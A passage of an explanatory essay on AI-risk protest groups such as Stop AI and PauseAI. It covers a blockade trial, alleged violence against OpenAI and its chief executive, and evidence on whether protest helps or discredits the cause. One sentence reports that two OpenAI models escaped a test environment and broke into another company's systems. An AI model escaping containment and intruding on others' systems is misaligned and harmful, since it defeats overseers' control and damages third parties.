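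Stop AI could answer that the blockade was meant to work through publicity, by alarming voters and legislators. But lawful protest can also win publicity, so this answer makes it harder to show that there was no legal alternative. A federal appeals court went further in *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a case about protesters who had disrupted a Tucson tax office over American policy in El Salvador. It ruled that necessity can never excuse this kind of indirect protest, because Congress could always change the policy. The ruling does not bind a California court trying a state crime, but a prosecutor can easily make the same argument to a jury.

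Some courts have been more open to the necessity defense. In 2019 an appeals court in Washington State overturned the conviction of Ken Ward, a climate activist who had closed a valve on an oil pipeline, because the trial judge had not let him argue necessity. Ward had offered evidence that decades of lawful campaigning on climate change had failed, whereas Stop AI was less than a year old when its members began blocking doors.

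Waiting for the danger to become more obvious might not help. People who fear superintelligence often expect it to arrive suddenly, so by the time anyone could prove in court that catastrophe was imminent, blocking a door would probably be useless. The defence suits dangers that are close and easy to see, and AI risk as these protesters describe it may never be both in time to act.

### The verdict and the jail term

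The District Attorney's office announced on 9 June 2026 that the jury had found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts. Krueger told reporters that the jury had rejected Kaufmyn's necessity defence. It is unclear from the verdict whether the jurors doubted the danger, its urgency or whether a padlock would help, so the verdict is poor evidence that ordinary people think AI is safe. Kaufmyn was surprised, given what Russell had told the jurors. "It really made me disappointed in humans," she said, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

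Judge Michael Begert later dismissed the count of interfering with a business. According to Mishaan, the reason was "first amendment issues". The law behind that count exempts constitutionally protected activity, which may be why the count failed while the trespass count stood.

Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, but she had to serve only seven, because each day counted as two. She also owed fines and fees, which she could settle with 128 hours of community service, and had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan said they would challenge the stay-away order. Kaufmyn had faced up to a year in jail and had guessed she would get about 30 days. She surrendered on 14 August, aged 69, almost eighteen months after the blockade.

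### What the case gained and cost

The trial got little publicity. On the morning it opened, about 20 members of Stop AI held a press conference on the steps of City Hall, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came. Kaufmyn blamed the short notice and thought many people were probably watching online. The conviction got wider coverage, but it was not always useful. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) relied on the prosecutors' account and did not mention why the group was there.

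Kaufmyn's week in jail apparently did more to spread her reasons than the trial did. The American broadcaster Democracy Now!, the Israeli site ynet and NDTV in India all covered her imprisonment. Both NDTV and IBTimes UK explained what she feared and mentioned Russell. This fits Lai's argument that people take civil disobedience seriously mostly because of the punishment, although nobody seems to have measured what readers thought of her reasons.

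Krueger said that Kaufmyn could go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". Police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Parks in December 1955 for refusing to give up her bus seat. Nine months earlier, they had arrested fifteen-year-old Claudette Colvin for the same refusal, but for decades few people had heard of Colvin. Parks became famous because local organisers used her arrest to launch a boycott that lasted more than a year. Stop AI has no comparable organisation, and it again drew a crowd of about 20 when it announced Kaufmyn's sentence. Kaufmyn denied that she was seeking martyrdom and said she wanted to sound the alarm.

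She bore most of the consequences herself. The case also let the District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, say publicly that the jury had rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety "as a means to an end". The order to stay away keeps one of Stop AI's lead organisers from joining protests at OpenAI's doors. Kaufmyn said the group had already begun to shift its attention from company executives to San Francisco's city supervisors, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". That may be a better use of a small group's time, though a city government has very little power over a global industry.

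Others have since used similar tactics. On 10 August 2026, four days before Kaufmyn went to jail, 13 students occupied OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington for two hours before being removed (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). But a protester quoted by Common Dreams (2026) talked about jobs and clean drinking water, and there is no sign that Kaufmyn's example inspired the students.

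### The threat attributed to Sam Kirchner

In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had told the police that Kirchner, then 27, was threatening to go to the company's San Francisco offices and "murder people". Goldman reports that Kirchner had also allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of Stop AI's leaders, during an internal dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence.

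A judge issued a warrant for Kirchner on the day of the lockdown because he had missed a hearing in the blockade case, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco*. He then disappeared, and nobody in Stop AI had seen him by the time Kaufmyn's trial began. In the livestreamed press conference, she pleaded with him to get in touch. No court has ruled on the alleged threat or assault.

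### The firebombing of Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It set a gate on fire but injured nobody. Less than an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Federal prosecutors allege that he had struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. They also say he was carrying kerosene and a document that called for killing AI executives and investors (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

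The state charged him with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, and the federal government added explosives and firearms charges. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had been in "a mental health crisis" and had no wish to harm anyone, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). Prosecutors say he planned the attack for weeks.

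*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June the police were looking for a young woman who had phoned the defendant's hotel to request a late checkout. They thought she might be a co-conspirator. On 8 July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial. Ward said the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment, according to *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). No verdict has been reported, so the charges are still allegations.

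Moreno-Gama had been in contact with both main protest groups, though neither counted him as a member. PauseAI said he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had flagged one as ambiguous. Stop AI said he had joined its online forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when someone told him firmly that it would.

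Both groups condemned the attack, as did the Future of Life Institute. When it happened, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. She had to answer questions about the firebomb, even though the group had expelled people for wanting to break the law.

Stop AI said it was deeply committed to nonviolence and had removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025. But Reichstadter spoke at the press conference it held when Kaufmyn's trial opened, and Gazetteer SF described him as still affiliated with the group. His own arrests over AI were for nonviolent actions, but his speaking at the press conference makes it harder for Stop AI to distance itself from him.

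### Who is responsible

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the AI Panic newsletter, blames the message. She told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence but is "raising the stakes about doom", and that prominent writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent. She thinks this can radicalise young, anxious people who are looking for a purpose, even if nobody tells them to hurt anyone. She regards the November lockdown as a warning that campaigners ignored.

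Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, objects to treating everyone who fears AI as one movement. He separates people who want to destroy technology by force from those who want regulation or a pause. By his account, the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints. He therefore advises engaging with critics of AI, and thinks it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups.

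The two disagree less than it seems, because speech can contribute to an attack without making the speaker guilty of it. If the allegations are true, warnings about extinction very probably influenced whom Moreno-Gama chose to attack. It is much harder to know whether he would have attacked anyone without those warnings. People in psychosis often build delusions from whatever frightening ideas are around them.

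Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that if warnings of catastrophe reliably produced violence, decades of climate activism should have led to far more attacks on oil executives. This is a fair but incomplete answer to the strongest version of Weiss-Blatt's claim, because climate campaigners seldom say that a few named companies may kill everyone within years.

The logic of necessity can also extend to violence, because someone who thinks that billions of lives at stake justify a padlock could use the same reasoning to justify a firebomb. The document attributed to Moreno-Gama even uses the logic of costly signals. According to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), he wrote that he had to lead by example to "show that I am fully sincere". King did not make nonviolence depend on how much was at stake, so campaigners have good reason to justify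 their actions by his conditions more than by the necessity defence.

Some people in AI safety already treat careless language as a danger. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips of his podcast remarks emerged. According to Transformer, he had told listeners that the right response to the AI race was to go to the companies' labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want the labs shut.

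Nobody appears to have polled the public on whether the attack changed its view of AI campaigners. Experiments on other causes suggest that violence reduces support for a movement. But Transformer found that AI insiders quickly condemned the attack, while many people on Reddit and Instagram joked about it or cheered. Those comments come from people who chose to post, so they don't show how common the feeling is. Altman wrote afterwards that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026).

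Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thinks the attack makes nonviolent organising more important, because it gives people "something other than violence to do". That is plausible, but only if frightened people stay in contact with the organisers. Stop AI's ban on talk of violence kept such talk off its forum, but by the group's own account it also ended the conversation with a young man who had just asked about violence, months before he allegedly tried to kill someone.

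## The fear that protest makes AI risk look unserious

Some people who are very worried about AI would object to the marches even if nobody had ever padlocked a door or thrown a firebomb, because they think any protest makes AI risk look like a fringe cause. In their view, this would seriously harm the field, since most of its influence comes from experts whom companies and governments take seriously.

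### What the inside game has won

The older approach, which campaigners call the inside game, is to seek influence through jobs, expert advice and lobbying instead of public pressure. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits it with several results. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set up a transparency regime for AI developers. Britain's AI Security Institute hired technical staff from leading labs to test models, and other countries copied it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 included rules on transparency and on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Safety researchers inside the companies won computing power for work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend.

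Much of this did not last. President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to delay and weaken its Act. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence, then broke up the team ten months later.

Outsiders also find it hard to check how the inside game is going. In one online argument about PauseAI, a critic compared AI policy to professional football, and the protesters to an amateur who wanders onto the pitch and makes the team look bad. Someone replied that none of the professionals was even trying to score. Another reply said this was completely false, but that its writer could not say more. That may well have been true, since officials and executives talk more freely in private, but the secrecy means donors and volunteers have to take many of the inside game's successes on trust.

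*The bottleneck is political will, not research*, a forum post from July 2026, offers a guess that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. It also reports that only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI mentioned a "takeover". The post blames a field in which "status rewards research over advocacy".

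### How protest could spoil it

After Stop AI began barricading OpenAI's doors, one forum commenter predicted that someone would throw soup at a painting within a year. The commenter thought such actions made the cause look lazy, ignorant and low-status, and that nobody in Silicon Valley would want to be associated with it. Engineers and officials depend on their colleagues' respect, so if they come to see AI risk as a protesters' cause, they have a reason to keep quiet about it even if they believe the risk is real.

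Thane Ruthenis raises a separate worry about newcomers in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (2025). He argues that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and best of all the first time. If the first attempt fails, they have already formed an opinion and are harder to persuade the next time. In early 2025 most people had no opinion about AI risk, and he feared that small marches would give them their first impression of it from "those crazy fringe protestors".

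*Don't associate AI safety with activism* argues that even protesters who behave perfectly can suffer from activism's bad reputation. Its writer shares PauseAI's goal and has met some members, who seemed good and thoughtful, but thinks the public increasingly sees activists as people who damage art, block roads and lie about their opponents. PauseAI does none of these things, but it uses similar slogans, symbols and pickets, so the writer expects the public to distrust it too.

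Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, worries more about how protest would affect people who don't take part. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), he warns that a popular movement would link sober organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". He argues that few outsiders know the field well, so they will judge it by what they see on the news, and its opponents will make sure they see the worst. He points to the damage done by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and AI safety donor whose company collapsed in a fraud.

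Leicht also thinks that organised protest could undermine existing support for AI regulation. In July 2025, 99 senators voted against a proposed ban on state AI laws, which he believes happened because opposition to the ban looked spontaneous. If donors had been openly building a movement, supporters of the ban could have called the opposition manufactured. PauseAI campaigned against the ban, but Leicht says in a footnote that its contribution was too small to matter.

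Ruthenis wants the general public to hear about AI risk as soon as possible, from comedians, podcasts and newspapers, and would accept protests once people know what the protests are about. Leicht, by contrast, rejects a popular movement altogether, partly because he expects other causes to take it over. He would prefer small groups with narrow concerns, such as artists worried about copyright.

The fear that protest makes AI risk look unserious involves four claims that researchers could test: that people think badly of activists, that this puts them off the cause, that it also discredits experts who don't protest, and that officials and engineers react more strongly than everyone else.

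### What people think of activists

The best-known evidence is *The Ironic Impact of Activists* (2013), by the psychologist Nadia Bashir and colleagues. They first asked Canadians and Americans to describe a typical feminist or environmentalist. People tended to describe someone militant, eccentric and unhygienic, according to Jarrett's *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists* (2014).

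The University of Toronto's *Haters* (2013) describes one of the main experiments, in which 89 students read a profile of a journalist. Some read that she was a "typical" feminist who went to rallies, and others that she was an "atypical" one who preferred gentler methods, such as fundraising social events. A third group read a profile that didn't describe her feminism. All the students then read the same article on women's rights, supposedly by her. Those who thought the typical feminist had written it were less inclined to get involved in women's rights themselves. A version with 140 American adults and a profile of an environmentalist had much the same result, partly because participants did not want to be associated with him.

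With three groups of about 30 students, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, and small studies that do find an effect tend to overestimate it. The students also reported only what they intended to do, minutes after reading the article.

Even taken at face value, the result suggests that matching the stereotype puts people off, not campaigning itself. The atypical feminist was also a campaigner, and her article put nobody off. Protesters have some control over whether they match the stereotype. The novelist Robin Sloan joined the San Francisco march of July 2026 because he admired its single precise demand. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) writes that he would have stayed away from a march about "AI BAD".

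Some stereotypes of activists are positive. Burrows, Selvanathan and Lickel asked American students what they associated with activists for racial justice, feminism and gay and transgender rights. "Moral" and "passionate" came up for every kind of activist. Students more often described activists from the disadvantaged group as "angry" and "strong", and allies from outside it as "pretentious" and "kind". It is unclear which set would apply to people protesting against a danger to everyone, but technically minded protesters in San Francisco seem more likely to be thought pretentious than angry.

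Protesters also have limited control over how the news media portray them to the public. Media researchers use the term "protest paradigm" for news coverage that dwells on odd clothes, noise and clashes with the police, and neglects what the protesters are demanding. In 1999 Douglas McLeod and Benjamin Detenber published an experiment in which people watched one of several television reports on the same anarchist protest. Viewers of the reports that sided most with the authorities were more critical of the protesters, less critical of the police and less willing to defend the protesters' right to speak.

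Coverage of a protest can now use an AI-generated image of the stereotypical protester instead of a photograph. The crowd at the March 2026 protest in San Francisco was mostly earnest white men with cryptic signs, such as "IT'S SMART ENOUGH". But Transformer reported that AI-generated coverage illustrated the protest with a pink-haired woman screaming into a megaphone in front of a banner about jobs.

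People who meet the protesters in person may react more mildly. One PauseAI volunteer says that passers-by are coldest when they think the group is in favour of AI, and that between a quarter and a half of people are open to the idea of extinction risk or have already heard of it. Another member says that people in Britain tend to find the group naive, or suspect it of working for Elon Musk, but don't find it sinister. *Don't associate AI safety with activism* describes activists as having an "aura of low-key evil". When this member asked for evidence, the writer admitted to having only a general impression, and neither side had done a survey.

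### Whether the dislike spreads

There is little evidence that disapproval of lawful marchers harms their cause. Gethin and Pons found no general backlash against large American protest movements unless they turned violent. Blockades are riskier, since dislike of extreme tactics also lowered support for the cause in five of the six experiments in *The activist's dilemma*. But PauseAI doesn't use such tactics, and critics who treat pickets and blockades as the same mistake are going beyond the evidence.

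The argument about first impressions is harder to dismiss, because the movements in those studies were mostly about subjects that people already knew. It depends on how many people would otherwise have heard about AI risk from someone more persuasive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a respected scientist would convince 20 of every 100 people who have never heard of AI risk, while a protest would convince only 10 and put the other 90 off for good. If all 100 would soon have heard the scientist anyway, the protest leaves the cause with 10 fewer supporters. If only 30 ever would have, the scientist would have convinced 6, so the protest leaves the cause with 4 more. The two come out equal if 50 would have heard the scientist.

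Ruthenis's argument therefore holds only if most people would soon get a better introduction to AI risk, which was far from certain in early 2025. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about existential risks, replied to him that the most persuasive messenger seems to be a leading AI professor in an outlet that people trust, which supports Ruthenis's view of who should speak first. The founder also agreed that activism won't really work until the public is informed, but thought that PauseAI did more good than harm because it helps to inform them.

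Evidence on whether experts are right to stay away from protests is mixed. Thürmer and colleagues found that a scientist's civil disobedience slightly lowered trust in the scientist's whole field, which is close to what Leicht fears. Research on radical flank effects gives some hope that moderates can gain instead, if the public can tell them apart from radicals. Leicht answers that the public won't be able to, because the same donors often fund both. He has a point, since the Future of Life Institute, one of the best-known organisations in the field, is also PauseAI's largest funder.

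But AI safety had an image problem in Washington that had little to do with marches. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, supplied much of the field's early money and staff. A former Biden official told Politico that in Washington "on the left they think EAs are the devil", Transformer reports. Leicht himself says that Trump administration officials watch where AI safety groups get their money and readily dismiss advice they can trace to the field's large donors. The groups that sought influence from the inside had largely caused this suspicion themselves, by being secretive and relying on a few funders.

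### Officials and engineers

Politicians don't seem to recoil from protest itself. In an experiment published in 2017, Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed Belgian politicians television reports of a demonstration and varied the details. The number of demonstrators and their agreement with each other mattered more than their worthiness and commitment. This is awkward for a movement whose marches have been small and whose coalitions have wanted several different things. The experiment compared one demonstration with another, so it doesn't show whether a small march is worse than none. One PauseAI member says politicians often put off lobbyists by asking where the protests are if the matter is so important, though the member admits this may not be the politicians' real reason.

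Much less is known about engineers. When Dazed visited the fast outside Google DeepMind in 2025, several researchers from DeepMind and Meta's nearby offices had stopped to talk. One came out during the interview because he thought "this discussion is important". Many more looked at the floor as they walked past. They may have been embarrassed for the protesters, worried about a photographer, or in a hurry. Trazzi reported support from DeepMind employees, but employees who found the fast ridiculous were unlikely to go over and say so.

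The hunger strikes put off some people who shared the strikers' fears. In the forum discussion *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, one commenter thought Reichstadter's fast was closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest, and expected it to reach almost nobody who didn't already agree.

People who work at AI companies, or would like to, clearly worry about their reputations. Before the San Francisco march of July 2026, a supporter wrote a post for AI company staff who were hesitant to attend. It addressed their fears of hurting their careers, being photographed, being called hypocrites and being associated with a radical crowd. The writer had felt some of these fears too. This doesn't show that protest makes engineers think the danger is less real. Protest may only make them less willing to appear in public with people who say the danger is real. That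 would still be a loss, because their alarm is stronger evidence than a stranger's.

### Whether small protests lead to large ones

In the comments on Ruthenis's essay, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US called the fear of backfire "baseless" and said that small protests are the only way to get to big ones. Ruthenis asked for evidence that small protests like hers help, though he couldn't show that they do harm. Elmore said that there was no good data but that she was confident in her model of social change.

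Both accept roughly the same theory of how protests grow. Some people will protest alone, some will join if they see ten others, and some only if they see a thousand. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a small difference between two groups can determine whether a protest grows. In his example, one person in a group of 100 will act alone, one will act after seeing 1 person act, one after seeing 2, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and soon all 100 are taking part. But if the person who needed to see 1 other needs to see 2 instead, the first person acts and nobody follows.

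If this is right, a small turnout is weak evidence about how close a movement is to growing rapidly. It also supports Ruthenis's strongest reply, which is that people who have never heard of AI risk won't join a protest of any size, so he would raise awareness before marching.

Another commenter, who had taken part in campaigns against an American internet piracy bill and a new railway station in Stuttgart, recalled that both had started with large protests. He thought that a movement which stays the same size for many months is unlikely to start growing. He seems to be mistaken about Stuttgart, where weekly demonstrations began with a handful of people in the autumn of 2009 and drew tens of thousands a year later, though the city had argued about the project for years by then. Elmore softened her claim slightly, saying that movements "exceedingly" rarely begin with huge protests. She gave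 the example of the Women's March, whose organisers could draw on a long history of smaller demonstrations.

Attendance at San Francisco protests has since grown and then shrunk again. Elmore said in early 2025 that it had been roughly constant, at 25 to 40 people. Stop the AI Race then drew nearly 200 in March 2026 and between 200 and 400 in July. In October about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office for the nationwide walkout, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). On 14 November about 150 called for a treaty between the United States and China, according to an AFP report in Enikos' *Stop The AI Race*.

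One small protest does seem to have helped cause that growth, in a way nobody had planned. Trazzi told Transformer that he had been frustrated by a small, brief PauseAI protest and wanted to do something harder to ignore. He fasted outside DeepMind and later led Stop the AI Race.

The October walkout suggests another route to national protest. Its organiser, Irreplaceable, launched only in August 2026 and reached 50 cities within about two months. According to KQED, its founders were climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions, so they presumably brought contacts and experience. This fits Elmore's point about the Women's March, but it also means that a national protest over AI did not have to wait for PauseAI's local ones to grow. A third commenter on Ruthenis's essay thought that a standing organisation would matter most after a shock, and compared Germany,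 where an established environmental movement quickly organised large street protests after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, with countries where almost nothing happened. The contrast is somewhat overstated, since Italy and Switzerland also turned away from nuclear power that year.

### What respectability costs

A lack of protest can also make AI risk look unserious. Someone who hears academic arguments that AI could kill everyone, but never sees anybody angry about it, may reasonably conclude that the people making the arguments don't quite believe them.

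In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher put a 5 per cent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Few people outside the field paid attention. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade and added, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" This time the warning came from a named insider who spoke plainly and seemed to mean it, and it brought tens of thousands of people to PauseAI UK. The number had hardly changed, though Hubinger's covered a shorter period.

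Advocates can also keep their standing by asking for less and less. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which staff of the leading companies published in July 2026. It asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, in case the world ever needs them. Its prominent signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist. But the letter did not ask any company to slow down, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause".

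Ruthenis's own idea for winning over technologists carries a similar risk. He suggests presenting today's AI as a "low-status sucker's game" and offering them grander technologies instead, such as uploading minds to computers. He mentions the idea reluctantly and expects most attempts to fail. Technologists who did accept this pitch might still not particularly want to stop anyone from building frontier AI.

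Advocates are sometimes right to ask for less than a pause. A tool for verifying a slowdown would be useful to anyone who wants a pause, and PauseAI's British chapter also backs smaller measures. But advocates who fear looking foolish may stop mentioning the larger aim, and the people they advise may never learn of it.

### Has AI risk lost standing?

Since 2025 many respected people have moved closer to the cause, when they would be expected to avoid it if protest had badly damaged it. Stuart Russell testified for a member of Stop AI who had padlocked a door. Senator Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares in Berkeley in February 2026, and by December he was using a Senate speech to call for a pause. Soares spoke at the San Francisco protest in March. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the staff letter, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a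 slowdown* (2026). The letter had more than 1,300 signers by September.

This is strong evidence against the prediction that protest would make AI risk unmentionable among serious people. It is also evidence against Ruthenis's belief that researchers and officials had made up their minds and would change them only after a catastrophe that killed millions. Some of the signers had surely been worried for years, but they had not said so jointly before.

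Campaigners can't claim credit for the letter or Hubinger's statement, though. The march past the three companies took place on 11 July, and the letter appeared on 28 July. In between, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. That disclosure explains the letter much better than a march of a few hundred people does. Another trigger for Hubinger's statement was the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic with a public warning, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

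These events also don't prove that protest did no harm. AI systems became more alarming in these years, which by itself would have raised the standing of people who had warned about them. Their standing might have risen faster without the protests. Russell is weak evidence too, because he had been warning about AI for more than a decade and his reputation was less at risk than a young engineer's would be.

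An experiment could settle at least whether protest makes AI risk look unserious to newcomers. Researchers would have one group read a news report of a march and another read about something unrelated, then give both groups the same article about AI risk by a respected scientist. If the march spoils newcomers' first impression, the group that read about it should find the scientist less convincing. About 1,600 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. Recruiting that many officials or AI engineers would be impossible, but a company could ask its own staff what they think of the protesters outside.

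## Whether companies and governments give way

Publicity and public sympathy slow AI development only if someone with the power to slow it decides to. For frontier AI, that power lies with the heads of a few companies and the governments that could regulate them.

A company or government usually yields when resisting looks worse than conceding. A company that resists can lose customers, investors' confidence or staff, and a politician can lose votes. In 1960 black students sat down at the whites-only lunch counter of a Woolworth's store in Greensboro, North Carolina, and regular customers stayed away. The campaign cost the store about $200,000, by one manager's account, and its profits for the year fell by half. It eventually agreed to serve everyone, which cost it much less than the protest had.

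British ministers gave way even faster in August 2020, after an algorithm marked down many school-leavers' exam grades. Students protested, and within days the government replaced the algorithm's grades with their teachers'. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 public challenges to AI systems and found that in quick wins like this, the harm had already happened, people could see who had caused it, and the institution had an easy alternative ready.

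A campaign to pause frontier AI has none of these advantages. The catastrophe it warns of has not happened, several companies would share the blame for it, and a company that stopped training would give up its main business. Pi and colleagues chose well-publicised cases, so their sample can't show how often challenges succeed, but it helps explain why some targets give way easily.

### Investors

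The sociologists Brayden King and Sarah Soule tested whether protests worry investors. They examined 342 protests against American companies that the *New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990, tracking each company's share price from twenty trading days before the protest to five days after.

Share prices move for many reasons, so King and Soule first worked out how each company's shares normally moved with the market. Suppose a share usually rises 1.2 per cent when the market rises 1 per cent. On a day when the market rises 0.5 per cent, the share should rise 0.6 per cent. If the share rises only 0.2 per cent, its "abnormal return" that day is −0.4 per cent. Adding up these daily differences gives an estimate of the protest's effect on the share price.

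The average total was −1.03 per cent, but it shrank to −0.40 per cent when King and Soule left out protests that coincided with other important company news, such as a merger or a lawsuit. The smaller figure is the better estimate, and it is still unlikely to be due to chance.

Returns were about 4 percentage points lower for protests over labour issues than for other protests, and about 5.6 points lower for protests over consumer issues. Each extra paragraph in the newspaper's report was associated with a further fall of 0.1 points. The size of the crowd, the number of organisations behind the protest and the presence of a boycott made no clear difference.

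This is fairly discouraging for marches over AI risk, which are about neither pay nor faulty products. King and Soule also found that companies already in the news a lot lost less value, presumably because investors had little left to learn about them, and few companies get more coverage than OpenAI or Google. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when protesters first came to their offices. Anthropic was preparing to sell some in September 2026, at a target valuation of $2 trillion, according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. A 0.4 per cent fall in the value of a company that size would be $8 billion, but executives could reasonably expect halting development to cost the company far more.

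### Politicians

The experiment on Belgian politicians mentioned earlier gives the best estimate of how much a demonstration can move lawmakers. In *Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017), 269 members of parliament, ministers and party leaders, 65 per cent of those asked, each watched two invented television reports of a march for a fairer asylum system. The reports varied in the number of marchers (about 500 or more than 5,000), whether they all wanted the same thing, whether they behaved peacefully or broke shop windows, and whether they planned to march again.

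The politicians then rated the protest from 0 to 10. The table shows how much each feature raised their ratings.

| Feature of the march | Importance of the issue | Agreement with the marchers | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large numbers | +0.35 | +0.28 | +0.44 |
| Unity | +0.28 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Peaceful behaviour | no clear effect | +0.38 | no clear effect |
| Plans to continue | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

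Together these features raised average agreement from 5.3 to 6.4. The politicians' existing views mattered much more. The model's predicted agreement was 8.6 for the most sympathetic kind of politician and 2.4 for the least. But the features had about the same effect on left-wing and right-wing politicians, and on specialists and newcomers.

Willingness to act a minute after watching a film does not guarantee a vote in parliament. The reports also described the larger crowd as bigger than expected and the smaller one as disappointing, so surprise may explain part of the effect. A march that draws 1,000 people when 200 were expected might therefore impress a politician more than its size suggests.

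Most AI protests have been smaller than the experiment's "small" march of 500, and some have had demands about as mixed as those of its "disunited" march, where some people wanted a better asylum policy and others wanted peace in Syria. But asylum was already a bitterly divisive issue in Belgium, and Wouters and Walgrave expect protests to have more influence on newer issues.

### How Europe turned against GM crops

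The closest precedent for what PauseAI wants is the campaign that kept most genetically modified (GM) crops out of Europe. Like AI, these crops came from a few powerful companies that expected large profits. Worldwide sales of GM seed rose from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. Opponents feared harm that had not yet happened, and most scientists thought they were exaggerating the danger.

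In the 1980s few Europeans had heard of genetic modification. A clearly labelled GM tomato purée sold well when two British supermarkets introduced it in February 1996, partly because it was cheaper. Several shocks followed over the next year. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. American GM soya began arriving in European ports that year, and in February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Neither mad cow disease nor Dolly involved GM crops, but the disease destroyed trust in official assurances about food, and both put the dangers of meddling with nature in the headlines.

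Campaigners' early actions against GM food were small and theatrical. Some occupied Monsanto's offices dressed as superheroes, others undressed at the World Food Summit, and Greenpeace blocked ships carrying soya. None of these protests seems to have drawn tens of thousands of people. Between 1996 and 1999, the share of people opposed to GM food rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain.

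Retailers gave way on GM food before most governments did. Friends of the Earth and others handed out leaflets at supermarkets, and in March 1998 the British chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products. The other large chains followed by spring 1999. Supermarkets could switch to conventional soya at little cost, and no chain wanted to be the last selling what newspapers called "Frankenstein food".

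European governments had several ways to restrict genetically modified (GM) crops. Austria and Luxembourg banned a GM maize in 1997 even though the European Union had approved it. Green parties were in government in France and Germany by the end of 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals, and together they had enough votes to do so. The EU approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004.

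Activists also destroyed crops in test fields, which made research more expensive. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though companies also had less reason to test crops they could not sell. Even after the moratorium ended, Europe grew only about 100,000 hectares of GM crops a year, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimates that the protests made the moratorium 30 to 50 percentage points more likely. The estimate is one person's judgement, and Harrison has taken part in AI protests, but the order of events supports a substantial effect. Without campaigners at their doors, supermarkets would have had little reason to connect mad cow disease with soya.

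| | GM crops in Europe, late 1990s | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
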